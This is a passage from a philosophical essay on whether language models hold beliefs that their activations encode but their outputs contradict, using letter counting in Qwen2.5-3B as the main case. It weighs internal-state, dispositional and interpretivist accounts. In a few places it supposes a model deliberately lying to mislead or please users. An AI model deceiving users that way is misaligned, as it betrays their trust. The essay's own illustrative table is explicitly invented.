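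Suppose, though, that a model answered every question in the table as if the count were 3 but still said "1" when asked for the number. Representationalists would have good reason to say that it believed there were three i's. Smithies would disagree. Writing about the 2019 book *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness*, Smithies argues that someone who draws conclusions from a principle but is not disposed to judge it true doesn't believe it. On this view, a belief must be able to produce a conscious judgment, so a system without consciousness has no beliefs, whatever experiments on letter counts show.

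Stich's test may instead be too hard for ordinary beliefs to pass. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that the states people express in words are less integrated than they seem, and that states which show only in non-verbal behaviour are more integrated than they seem, so both are equally good candidates for belief. If the model says "1" but doesn't go on to deny that there are more i's than t's, its output is isolated too. The encoded 3 would then be no worse a candidate for belief than the model's answer, though that is a reason to doubt both.

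### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein turn the internal approach into a list of requirements. They look inside the model partly because the usual way of finding out how strongly people believe something doesn't work. An experimenter can pay a person 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if a claim turns out true and 1 − x² dollars if it turns out false, where x is the probability the person announced. Someone whose real credence is q then expects to receive

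q[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − q)(1 − x²),

which is highest when x = q. With a credence of 0.7, for example, announcing 0.7 is worth 79 cents on average and announcing 1 is worth 70. A language model can't collect the money and may have no use for it. On the other hand, researchers can inspect and edit everything that happens inside it.

| Standard | What it requires | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | What researchers decode is mostly true, on questions where the model should have true beliefs | True beliefs should help to explain why the model succeeds |
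| Coherence | The decoded attitudes roughly obey logic and probability, survive rephrasing, and extend to combinations such as "A and B" | Otherwise it is unclear what the model's view is |
| Uniformity | One decoding method works across subjects | Researchers can then read beliefs about matters where they don't know the truth |
| Use | The model tends to use the state, in a role appropriate to belief, to work out its output | Beliefs guide action |

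A state can meet all four criteria to different degrees, and the more it satisfies them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief. The criteria apply to representations of whether a sentence is true, so using them to assess a decoded letter count means extending them somewhat.

The count seems to meet Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement, since probes usually recover it. But they require accuracy because true beliefs should explain success, and models that do little better than guessing have little success to explain.

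Coherence is mostly untested. A classifier designed to pick one count can't output both one i and three for the same word, so its consistency isn't evidence about the model. A better test would be to add up the decoded counts for all 26 letters, which should total 12 for "distribution". Requiring perfect scores would be too strict, though. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds little exact coherence in models' representations, and suggests measuring how far they depart from it instead of treating coherence as all or nothing.

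The count does badly on uniformity because Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter and layer. This may be evidence about the probes more than about belief. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, and accept that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, though not a single belief-like representation.

### Use on this occasion, or as a rule

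The remaining standard, use, is the one a suppressed answer is most likely to fail. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate it with an imagined model that is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. The model recommends the umbrella. When researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, it recommends the newspaper instead. This change is evidence that the model was using the representation.

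A model can use the right answer even when it gives a wrong one. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker. A model trying to mislead people about spelling would need the correct count to avoid saying it, so its wrong answers would depend on the right ones. Qwen2.5-3B's answers hardly seem to depend on the correct count, because the model says "1" whether the count is one, two or three. So the encoded count fails even this generous version of the standard.

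Herrmann and Levinstein write that the model must "tend to use" the representation, so a single failure to use it does not show that the model lacks the belief. People also sometimes fail to use their beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum discuss Schwitzgebel's example of someone who reads an email saying that a bridge will be closed, drives towards it anyway, and remembers the email only on the way. They hold that this person had stored the belief but failed to access it. If a belief had to be used on every occasion, this kind of forgetting would be impossible by definition.

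But if use is a tendency, the model must use the state on other occasions. Among the cases of suppression, no one has identified such occasions for letter counts in Qwen. The evidence is better for GPT-J, whose later layers did not overturn the early answers when Halawi and colleagues gave it correctly labelled examples, and for Llama-3.2-3B, which gave correct totals when commas separated the apples. But two prompts that call for the same number need not involve the same internal state, so researchers would still have to show that the state that produces the right total with commas is also present, and overridden, when spaces separate the apples.

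One drawback of relying on the general tendency is that it makes the overridden state a belief because of what similar states do in other passes, even though this one has no effect on the answer. A standing belief that the model fails to use fits this description better than an active judgment does, but the evidence from probes and lenses is about the active state.

### Evidence that models meet the standards

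Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four standards, using linear probes on the residual stream and on individual attention heads. Large models scored well on accuracy. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which Mendozza and Søgaard treat as evidence of use. Coherence was moderate, and training the probes on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects. Results were especially encouraging for individual heads. They conclude that language models can have attitudes to propositions on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which roughly requires only that a state play a small core of belief's usual causal role.

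This is the most direct support so far for Premise 3, but it concerns models in general. In summarising their findings, Mendozza and Søgaard don't single out questions where a model encodes the right answer and outputs a wrong one, and those questions could easily be exceptions. A direction might generally satisfy the standard by affecting the output on most questions, yet have little effect where a strong habit favours another answer. For example, the steering by Ying and colleagues had the least effect where the model initially favoured the wrong answer. Steering also shows what happens when researchers push on a direction, often harder than the model's own activations would, but not whether the direction was influencing the answer before they pushed.

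Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models represent the world, but leave open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. They note that even on Fodor's view, a representation has to play the right part in a larger system, usually alongside desires, to count as a belief. A representation may not be playing that part if a small change in the prompt stops it from guiding the output.

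Goldstein and Levinstein add evidence from coding agents, language models that use tools to carry out long programming tasks, in the 2026 version of their paper. These agents break a goal into steps, run tests and change the plan when it fails, which is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and desires. But they also observe that users supply the goals, that an agent typically starts each session with no memory of the last, and that its behaviour reflects a mixture of training and instructions with no clear order of priority. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) is more positive about the most capable models. It tests how coherently models act in medical screening, the bluffing game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments, and concludes that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting what they do.

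None of this applies easily to a small base model that produces one token after "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that unstable answers might sometimes be a sign of lying, where the model believes one thing and says another to serve a stable goal such as pleasing the user. But answering "1" for nearly every word would not please a user who wanted the count, and a base model has not been trained to please users.

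## Belief as a set of dispositions

On dispositional theories, to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways, whatever internal processes produce those dispositions. These theories leave much less room for beliefs that don't show in what the believer says than theories that treat beliefs as internal states. This makes Premise 4, that the wrong output is a failure of expression, hard to defend for a model that answers "1" however the question is phrased.

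### What a believer is disposed to do

A disposition is a tendency that something can have without showing it. Salt in a packet is soluble because it would dissolve in water. Gilbert Ryle, whose 1949 book helped start the dispositional approach, thought that belief, unlike solubility, shows itself in many ways. Someone who believes that the ice is thin will say so and object when others deny it. They will also be prone "to skate warily, to shudder, to dwell in imagination on possible disasters". Schwitzgebel quotes this passage in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) and claims Ryle as a forerunner.

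Robert Stalnaker's 1984 version defines belief and desire together. As quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), it holds roughly that to believe p is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if p and your other beliefs were true. A person who wants to stay dry and takes an umbrella acts in a way that would satisfy that desire if it were raining. Someone who likes getting wet may believe just as firmly that it is raining and leave the umbrella at home. So we can infer a belief from behaviour only if we assume something about desires.

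Under Stalnaker's formula, the beliefs we attribute to a language model depend on the desires we assume it has. Suppose a model answers "1" when asked how many i's are in "distribution". If it wants to give the correct count, or has some state that plays the part of this desire, "1" would satisfy that desire if the word had one i, so the model seems to believe that it has one. If it wants to mislead the user, "1" would satisfy that desire if the word had three i's, so the formula no longer counts against a belief that there are three. If it only wants to predict the next token, "1" is evidence of what it believes people write, not of what it believes about the word. If it has no desires at all, the formula gives it no beliefs.

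Schwitzgebel's account of belief starts from a stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that people associate with a given belief. For the belief that there is beer in the fridge, some of these are behavioural, such as going to the fridge when you want a beer. Others are cognitive, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. Others are phenomenal, meaning dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise at finding the fridge empty. Schwitzgebel does not try to define belief without mentioning other mental states. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for having the belief. The more of them a person has, and the more central they are to the stereotype, the more accurate it is to say that the person has the belief.

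The stereotype for believing that "distribution" has three i's would include answering "3" when asked how many it has, agreeing that it has more than two, and setting aside three i tiles to spell it in Scrabble. It would not include facts about what a probe can decode from the believer's brain.

### Does the model believe that there is one i?

People can have a belief and still fail to show it. Schwitzgebel's character Joe believes there is beer in his fridge but may not admit it to a thirsty guest, because he is stingy. This failure is excused because it happens only in a narrow range of circumstances, and Joe will behave like any other believer once the guest has gone. But if Joe understands the question and sincerely denies having beer, and nothing outside him makes him deny it, the natural conclusion is that he doesn't realise the beer is there.

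The base Qwen model's letter counts look like that second denial. Nothing in the prompt discourages a correct answer, and there is no sign of a goal that a lie would serve. The model might have misunderstood the question, since a base model continues text and may not treat the prompt as a question. But then its answer of "1" would not be a failure to express a belief about the word either.

This objection to Premise 4 is often overstated as the claim that the model has the dispositions of someone who believes that there is one i. The model outputs "1" for nearly every word, whereas someone with beliefs about spelling would give different answers for different words. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that, on theories like Stalnaker's, even a simple learning agent could have beliefs if it responded to changes in its environment in ways that promoted its goals. But Qwen's letter counts hardly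 depend on the word, like the answer of someone who says "fine" whenever anyone asks how they are.

If the "1" is only an isolated habit, the model has no belief about the count, and the argument for belief fails just as it would if the model believed the wrong number.

Dispositions can also be mixed. In another of Schwitzgebel's examples, Geraldine sincerely denies that her son smokes marijuana, yet she is suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes. Schwitzgebel calls this in-between believing. Geraldine is quite confident on each occasion, sometimes that her son smokes and sometimes that he doesn't, so her state differs from a credence of 0.6. Schwitzgebel thinks that once someone has described all of her dispositions, there is no further question about what she really believes.

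Forgetting produces similar cases. Schwitzgebel was gradually forgetting the phone number of an old flat. At first he could recite it, later he needed a prompt, and he expected that eventually he would only be able to pick it from a list. Gemma almost never answered "Volvo Buses", even though a probe of its activations ranked that answer above "BMW". This resembles the late stages of forgetting, although the probe's ranking is not something Gemma itself does. On Schwitzgebel's account, a full description of what Gemma would and wouldn't do leaves nothing else to find out about whether it has the belief, though a representationalist might still ask whether the belief is stored somewhere in Gemma.

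### The reply from masks

A defender of Premise 4 can reply that dispositions don't always show themselves even in the right conditions. The simplest theory of dispositions, which philosophers call the simple conditional analysis, is

S is disposed to give response m to stimulus s if and only if S would give m on receiving s.

An object can have a disposition without showing it when tested. A glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, but the packing masks this disposition, so the glass would not break if someone struck it. Perhaps a late layer masks the model's disposition to answer "3" in the same way.

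Masking differs from what philosophers call finking, which removes a disposition just before it can act. *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* (Handfield and Bird, 2007) illustrates the difference with a fire that could burn a house down. If steel plates drop around the fireplace when the fire gets too hot, they mask the fire's disposition to spread, because the fire is still burning. If a sprinkler puts the fire out, the disposition is gone. A late layer seems more like the steel plates. The model's weights don't change during a pass, so any disposition they give it to answer "3" is still there when it outputs "1".

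Llama-3.2-3B's apple counts illustrate the reply. When Venkatesh replaced the output of one late MLP, the model's answers came close to the right number, so something in the network tended towards roughly the right answer and the MLP interfered with it.

But packing material is not part of the glass, and the MLP is part of the model.

### Can something mask its own disposition?

Handfield and Bird discuss an example from human arithmetic in which Saul adds 189 and 277, forgets to carry, and answers 456 instead of 466. One explanation is that he is disposed to add correctly but something masks the disposition. Handfield and Bird accept this explanation if a loud noise distracted him, but reject it if the cause is a lasting feature of Saul himself, such as a poor memory, because then he lacks the disposition to get such sums right.

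They compare him to a nuclear reactor. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to melt down. If a fail-safe drops moderating rods into the pile whenever radiation gets too high, the uranium itself still has that disposition, but the system of uranium, rods and fail-safe does not. Similarly, a person whose body produces lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, is not lactose intolerant, rather than having an intolerance that the enzyme masks.

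On this view, even if the first 35 of Qwen2.5-3B's 36 layers were disposed to produce "3", it would not follow that the whole model was. The argument that the model has the belief would therefore need a reason to attribute the disposition of those layers to the whole model.

Handfield and Bird allow, for the sake of argument, that a temporary internal mask may leave a disposition in place. If Saul is drunk, he may still be disposed to add correctly. Some of the interference described earlier is similarly temporary, because it depends on the prompt. Correct labels stopped GPT-J's later layers from overturning right answers, and adding commas corrected Llama-3.2-3B's count of ten apples. This kind of interference is more like a loud noise or a few drinks than a poor memory. But Qwen answers "1" for almost every word, and that tendency is as permanent as its weights. The mask reply is therefore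 weakest for letter counting, the case it was meant to address.

Other philosophers think that even lasting internal masks are possible. Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, sets out a dispute between Randolph Clarke and Sungho Choi. As a boy playing American football, Clarke broke free of the defenders, ran for the goal and dropped the ball. He says he was disposed to carry the ball all the way, and that his disposition to drop it acted as a mask. Choi replies that if this reasoning worked, aluminium would be disposed to rust, masked by the oxide layer it forms, and a healthy bird would be disposed to fall out of the sky, masked by its ability to fly. Choi thinks these results are absurd, and that nobody has found a principled way to accept Clarke's cases without also accepting these results.

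Lauren Ashwell's example of a berry supports the opposite conclusion. The berry has poisonous flesh and a skin that people can't digest, so anyone who swallows it whole is unharmed. It still seems right to call the berry poisonous, although the skin is a normal and lasting part of it.

Whether the model is more like the berry or the bird depends partly on experimental results. Breaking the berry's skin exposes a poison that was already there. The model would be like the berry if removing a late component's contribution made it output a "3" that earlier layers were already promoting. The bird's weight pulls it down, but the bird as a whole works so that it stays up. If the earlier layers contain only information from which a count could be computed, and the rest of the network never turns that information into an answer, the model lacks even a pull towards "3" that could be masked.

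Kittle suggests that much of the disagreement comes from not fully specifying the conditions under which a disposition holds. A metal rod may break when dropped at 10 to 20 kelvin but not at room temperature, so "disposed to break when dropped" refers to different properties in a laboratory and in a kitchen. Similarly, a bird is disposed to fall in a vacuum. Both sides can accept that a model is disposed to answer "3" with one of its components disabled, if that is what happens, and still dispute whether that disposition is relevant to what the model believes.

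Dispositions also differ in how reliably they have to show themselves. Kittle suggests that a young footballer might count as disposed to carry the ball all the way after succeeding in 30 percent of relevant cases, and as disposed to drop it after doing so in 20 percent. If two outcomes exclude each other, and the dispositions require them in at least a and b of the same cases, something can have both dispositions only if

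a + b ≤ 1.

Low thresholds therefore allow for Clarke's two dispositions, but they are less helpful for belief. If being disposed to give an answer 30 percent of the time were enough for believing it, a model that answered "1" in 65 percent of cases and "3" in 35 percent would believe both that the word has exactly one i and that it has exactly three. A threshold above one half rules this out, but then the model doesn't count as believing the answer it gives less often.

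Even if internal masks are possible, we still need a way to decide which part of the model is the mask. Handfield and Bird call this the privileging problem. If Saul has one disposition to answer 466 and another to answer 456, we need a reason to say that the first shows which rule he is following. Pointing to the part of his brain that adds correctly doesn't help, because we then need a reason to choose that part over a larger one that includes his poor memory.

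The same problem arises for layers. Suppose that in some model the early layers favoured "1" and a late layer raised "3" above it. Most people would say that the model had worked out the answer, not that it really believed there was one i and the late layer masked this belief. If a late layer counts as a mask only when it lowers the right answer, the classification depends on our knowledge of spelling and not on anything about the model. Handfield and Bird think that an evolutionary account of what different parts of the brain are for might solve the problem in people. The nearest equivalent for a model is its training, but training adjusts early and late layers together to improve the final prediction, so it gives no obvious reason to treat what the early layers favour as the model's real opinion.

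### Seven ways of asking for the same count

This leaves open which conditions we should consider when we ask what a model is disposed to do. The table gives invented results for one model. It shows the percentage of samples in which the model gives each count for "distribution", for the plain question and for six other ways of getting an answer.

| Condition | "1" | "3" | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
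| Plain question | 96 | 3 | 1 |
| Rephrased question | 90 | 6 | 4 |
| Multiple choice, with options 1 to 4 | 55 | 35 | 10 |
| The model spells the word out first | 12 | 80 | 8 |
| The model reasons step by step first | 7 | 88 | 5 |
| Researchers remove a late component's push towards "1" | 20 | 62 | 18 |
| Further training on letter counts for other words | 1 | 97 | 2 |

Rephrasing is the easiest condition to accept as normal, because a belief about a word shouldn't depend on whether someone asks "How many i's are in it?" or "Count the i's." With rephrasing, "3" was at 6 percent, so the original error doesn't look like a misunderstanding of the question, as it would have if "3" had risen to 90 percent.

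A multiple-choice question tests only recognition. The rate of 35 percent is 10 points above what random guessing among four options would produce, and the model still picks "1" more often. This is much weaker evidence of recognition than Rana found for facts in the larger models.

When the model spells the word out first, it gets 80 percent right. But the spelling also gives it new input, because the later passes that produce the count can attend to each letter separately.

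Robert Audi's distinction between a dispositional belief and a disposition to believe applies here. You have a dispositional belief about the month you were born in. You have probably never considered whether 7,312 is greater than 41.6, but you would agree at once if someone asked. On Audi's view, you were disposed to form that belief but needn't have already held it. Similarly, a computer can display a number because it has it on file or because it has just calculated it.

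A model that reaches 3 only after spelling the word out may have only the second kind of disposition. Its weights store the spelling and some ability to count, which together let it work out the answer. Researchers could check this by asking the model to count letters in made-up words. If spelling them out helped just as much, the improvement would probably come from counting, since the model couldn't have stored a count for a word that wasn't in its training data.

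Step-by-step reasoning is harder to classify because its role depends on the question. It probably helped the models retrieve stored facts in the tests by Calderon and colleagues, and so brought out beliefs they already had. For the letter count, a model would most likely spell the word and add up the i's in its visible reasoning, and so form a new belief.

Testing the mask reply requires editing the model's activations, but the edit must not supply the answer. Copying in the activations from a prompt whose answer was 3 would do that. Removing the same push towards "1" for every word would be fairer, because the model would then have to supply the correct count itself. But even a clean result would have little bearing on belief according to Schwitzgebel (2025). *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* holds that belief depends only on what is on the surface,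 meaning behaviour, conscious experience and the transitions in thought that connect them, and not on neural states or low-level architecture. What a person would say after an operation on their brain is not usually part of what they believe now, and the same seems true of what a model would output with a component switched off.

Further training changes even more, because it adjusts the weights, which are the basis of whatever dispositions the model has. The 97 percent in the last row therefore reflects the dispositions of the retrained model rather than the original. Similarly, someone who would become fluent in Welsh after lessons isn't necessarily disposed to speak it today. The result may show that the original model had spelling information that the training could build on, but even that is uncertain if the training was long enough to teach the model how words are spelled.

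### How the choice of conditions changes the verdict

The overall result depends on which rows are included. Across the first three, the model answers "1" in an average of 80 percent of cases and "3" in 15 percent. Adding the two rows in which it writes something first changes the averages to 52 and 42 percent. With all seven rows, they are 40 and 53 percent. If a disposition to give an answer requires giving it in more than half of cases, the same model is disposed to answer "1" on the first two selections and "3" on the last. Giving each row equal weight is also arbitrary, since users may ask plain questions thousands of times for every time a researcher edits an activation.

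If any condition that brings out the right answer were enough for belief, models would have far too many beliefs. Any model that can spell a word and count would already have a correct belief about how often each of the 26 letters occurs in it. A model that can multiply on paper would already have a correct belief about the product of any two numbers it could manage. The same standard would also give models false beliefs, because some steering direction or insistent user could presumably get the model to answer "2". A defender of the argument for belief can't count the conditions that lead to 3 and ignore those that lead to 2 just because 3 is correct.

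The table below shows what each version of the theory implies about the invented model. The entry for Schwitzgebel's account leaves aside whether the model is conscious.

| Version | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Answers to ordinary questions settle belief | It believes that there is one i, unless it gives the same answer for every word |
| Stalnaker's formula, assuming a desire to answer correctly | It acts as if there were one i until it spells the word out, and mostly as if there were three afterwards |
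| Schwitzgebel's stereotype | Mixed; it does not clearly believe that there are three, and which description is better depends on the purpose |
| Masks allowed only if external or temporary | It isn't disposed to answer "3" to the plain question |
| Lasting internal masks allowed | It may have a masked disposition to answer "3", if there is a reason to treat the late component as the mask |
| Audi's distinction | It is disposed to form the belief that there are three, but may not have it yet |

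Only the fifth verdict gives Premise 4 much support, and nobody has yet supplied the reason it depends on. On the second and sixth, the model forms a belief by working something out, which is different from the claim at issue in the argument. If the model believes that there are three i's only after writing out twelve letters, it did not believe this when it answered "1".

Schwitzgebel's verdict is the least definite, and he would see that as an advantage. He describes a child who has memorised that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. It is fine to say that she believes it when predicting her score in a quiz on dates, but not in other contexts. Similarly, someone deciding whether to trust the invented model's one-word answers should not credit it with knowing the count. Someone who uses it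 only with step-by-step reasoning might reasonably credit it with knowing the count, as long as they don't infer that it already had the right answer before it started reasoning.

### If belief requires conscious experience

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call dispositional theories wide if they include phenomenal dispositions and narrow if they don't. Stalnaker's theory is narrow and Schwitzgebel's is wide. In the 2025 paper, Schwitzgebel says a system with no conscious experiences could at best be a borderline or in-between believer, however closely its behaviour matched the stereotype.

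If full belief requires consciousness and language models aren't conscious, the invented model doesn't fully believe, in any of the seven conditions, that there are three i's. It also doesn't fully believe that there is one, or that Paris is the capital of France. The requirement affects every candidate belief in the same way, so it can't help us choose between an encoded answer and an output one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also doubt that belief requires consciousness. They argue that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs while remaining unsure whether they were conscious.

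Consciousness matters more to the idea of a hidden belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Muscovite in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are wrong and tells nobody. On a wide theory, this person has the belief partly because of what they silently say to themselves and the disapproval they privately feel. A model without experiences feels no private disapproval. Its remaining dispositions concern what it would write and infer, and Schwitzgebel ultimately explains inference in terms of behaviour and experience too. So if an encoded 3 never affected anything a nonconscious model would write, the model would have none of the dispositions that make up the belief that there are three i's.

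A conscious model could in principle be like the Muscovite, and experience a judgment that there are three i's while it wrote "1". Even then, it would need an excuse for not writing "3" to count clearly as believing that there are three. Schwitzgebel thinks we readily ascribe beliefs to someone who is silent because of paralysis. But when a being feels confident that something is true and, for no reason, has no inclination to assert it or act on it, he expects our intuitions about whether it believes the thing to break down or disagree.

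## Belief as what best explains behaviour

Unlike dispositional theories, which start from a single belief and the dispositions that go with it, interpretivism starts from everything a system does. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them, as a package, makes good sense of its behaviour, and it has whichever ones do this best. Goldstein and Levinstein call it the most radical view of what it takes to have a psychology, because it doesn't directly matter whether the system has internal states of any particular kind.

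This seems to count against the claim that a model believes an answer it never outputs. But interpretivists disagree about what evidence an interpreter may use, and one of them, David Lewis, would allow activations.

### Interpreting a stranger

Donald Davidson asked how anyone could come to understand a person whose language they don't speak. The interpreter can't start from the speaker's beliefs, because finding those out in any detail requires understanding what the speaker says. Davidson argues in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that the interpreter therefore has to work out meanings and beliefs together. Suppose a woman utters the same sentence whenever it rains. You can conclude that it means "it's raining" only if you assume she is usually right about the weather. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter should assume more generally that the speaker is mostly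 consistent and mostly right. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that this applies first to obvious matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room, so the speaker can still be wrong about monetary policy.

A charitable interpreter has to make sense of the speaker's behaviour as a whole, and making one answer right can make many others wrong. An interpreter who had seen only the letter-counting prompts, where the right answer was always at least 1, could make almost every answer from the base Qwen model true by translating "1" as "at least one". But the model presumably uses "1" in sums and dates as everyone else does, so that translation would make it wrong there. The better interpretation is that "1" means one and the model gets letter counts wrong. None of its answers in the study give a charitable interpreter reason to add the belief that "distribution" has three i's, even though that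 belief is true.

### Dennett's test

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) argues that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if you can predict its behaviour reliably and extensively by taking the intentional stance. You treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, you can predict that a chess computer won't take your knight because it "knows" that it would then lose a rook. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, in which you predict what an alarm clock will do from the physics of its parts, and the design stance, in which you predict it more easily by assuming that the clock will work as designed.

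Dennett contrasts this with the idea that physiologists could find out whether you believe there is milk in the fridge by examining your brain, even if you refused to tell them. He agrees that belief is an objective matter, but thinks that only the success of the intentional strategy can confirm that a belief exists, so a probe that recovers a 3 would not be enough.

One of Dennett's rules for ascribing beliefs seems to support the argument for belief. Under this rule, an interpreter ascribes all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. Qwen's training evidently made the spelling of "distribution" available. But the rule is only a starting point for prediction, and here it leads to the wrong prediction. A much simpler rule from the design stance, that the model answers "1" when asked for a letter count, predicts nearly all its answers.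 Ascribing a belief in the right count doesn't improve these predictions, so Dennett would have no reason to do it. He would also have little reason to ascribe a belief that there is one i, because the simple rule predicts the answers just as well without it.

Other behaviour could change this. The model might give "3" a higher probability for words with three i's than for other words, which would be a form of hesitation. It might correct itself, or succeed at other tasks that depend on the count. Suppose the model always switches from "1" to "2" or "3" when someone asks "Are you sure?", and is tested on a set of words, half with two i's and half with three. An observer who ignores the true count can predict the new answer only half the time. If an observer who assumes that the model believes the true count is right 85 percent of the time, ascribing the belief helps to predict the model's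 behaviour. One such success would still fall far short of the large body of predictions that Dennett requires, and the model might have worked out the count only after the follow-up question.

### Lewis's interpreter can look inside

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including all his parts, however small, and how they causally depend on one another. From this we have to work out his beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Chalmers points out that Davidson's interpreter, by contrast, has only behaviour, and he places Dennett in the same broadly behaviourist tradition. Chalmers also adds a version for AI, in which the interpreter starts from a system's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history.

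For Lewis's interpreter, then, the decodable 3 counts as evidence, and so do the results of patching and ablation, since they show what depends on what. Lewis was asking how the physical facts about Karl determine what he believes, not how anyone could find out what he believes in practice. With a language model, though, researchers can come close to having the data that Lewis only imagined.

But the data alone don't determine what they are evidence of. Lewis connects the physical facts to beliefs through common-sense principles, from which he explicitly excludes specialist scientific findings. Three of these principles are relevant to the letter count.

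Under his version of charity, an interpreter makes allowances for a person's evidence and training, and even ascribes mistakes that we would have made in the same position. Miscounting letters is partly excusable in a system that receives tokens instead of letters. So this principle doesn't clearly favour ascribing the true belief, although the spelling information in the model's activations makes the mistake less excusable.

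A second principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis wants to express this using expected value. Let p₁ and p₃ be the model's credences that the word has one i and three i's, and suppose that a correct answer is worth 1 to it and a wrong answer 0. The expected value of answering "1" is then p₁, and that of answering "3" is p₃. If p₃ is 0.8 and p₁ is 0.1, answering "1" makes no sense. An interpreter could rescue the belief by adding a desire to say "1" for its own sake, worth b. Answering "1" is then at least as good if

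p₁ + b ≥ p₃,

so b has to be at least 0.7. The model would have to value saying "1" nearly as much as being right, and we would need some independent reason to think it has such an odd desire.

The third principle is that a person's beliefs should normally show in what they are disposed to say, unless they have a reason for deception or secrecy. The model shows no sign of having such a reason. However, "normally" leaves room for exceptions. Lewis also counts the sentences that Karl "could be made to utter", and for the model these might include a "3" that it outputs after spelling the word.

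The difference between Lewis and Davidson matters most when two models would give the same output to every possible prompt. Suppose one computes the letter count in its middle layers and discards it, while the other never computes it. An interpreter who has only behaviour to go on must ascribe the same beliefs to both. Lewis's interpreter could treat them differently, but it is hard to see which of his principles would require this, since a discarded count gives the model no reason to do anything and never shows in its output.

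In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) came to think he had stated the problem too individualistically, because Karl isn't a unique being. Perhaps an interpreter should also consider what a state usually does in others of the same kind. If similar models used an encoded count to answer questions, that might support treating the count as a belief in Qwen too. But there is no obvious way to decide which models are of the same kind.

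There may also be no single right interpretation. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes this as the lesson of the work on indeterminacy that began with W. V. Quine. The same letter-counting answers fit a model that believes there is one i, a model with no belief about the count, and a model that believes there are three but likes saying "1". Lewis accepts that if the physical facts don't settle which interpretation is right, nothing else does.

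### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder turn the interpretivist idea into an experiment. They ask whether a single number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, can predict how a model responds to many different prompts about the same case.

The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model reads a patient's profile, and the question is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of the transcript of a Werewolf game, and the question is whether a certain player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment and has to predict which of two conditions produced the higher average.

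Each model answered 16 prompts about every case, one asking for a numerical probability, two for a rating on a five-point scale, and 13 for a decision. Twelve of the decision prompts came in matched sets of three. For example, one prompt tells the model to recommend screening if the probability of disease is at least 20 percent. Another offers a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not. A third states that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. If q is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when 4q − (1 − q) is above zero, or when q is above 20 percent. A model that applies one belief consistently should therefore make the same decision all three times.

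For each case, Smolin and Wilder infer a hidden number z between 0 and 1. The chance that the model says yes to decision prompt j is

logit Pr(yes to prompt j) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z),

where logit(x) is the logarithm of x/(1 − x). The slope βⱼ must be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes a yes more likely. The two constants belong to the prompt and stay the same for all cases. Suppose βⱼ is 3 and αⱼ is 4.16, which puts the tipping point at z = 0.2. The model would then say yes about 83 percent of the time when z is 0.3 and about 8 percent of the time when z is 0.1. The numerical probability fixes the scale, because the statistical model assumes that it equals z on average.

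The test is to infer z from some answers and use it to predict the rest. Smolin and Wilder predicted the 13 decisions from the three probability judgments, and the judgments from the decisions. For highly capable models, the predictions explained 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers, and concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95. Concordance extends AUROC to answers with more than two values, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Less capable models scored much lower, and some treated equivalent prompts differently, for instance by requiring a higher probability when the decision was a bet. These framing effects largely disappeared in the strongest model.

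For the most capable models, the predictions also held up when the researchers fitted the formula on two domains and two ways of framing the decisions, then tested it on the third of each. This is good evidence that the answers come from something more general than a separate habit for each prompt. It does not show that the models' beliefs affect much beyond these decisions, since all 16 prompts concern the same unknown fact. The prompts also told the models to reason before answering, so the results give little evidence about what a model believes during a single pass.

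The method could not, even in principle, find a belief that never affects output. Once the researchers have fitted the constants, they infer z from

P(z | answers) ∝ P(z) × Pr(answer 1 | z) × Pr(answer 2 | z) × …,

where P(z) describes how common each value is across cases. Activations appear nowhere in this formula. If a model answered every prompt about "distribution" as if the word had one i, its inferred degree of belief in three would be low, even if a probe recovered 3 perfectly.

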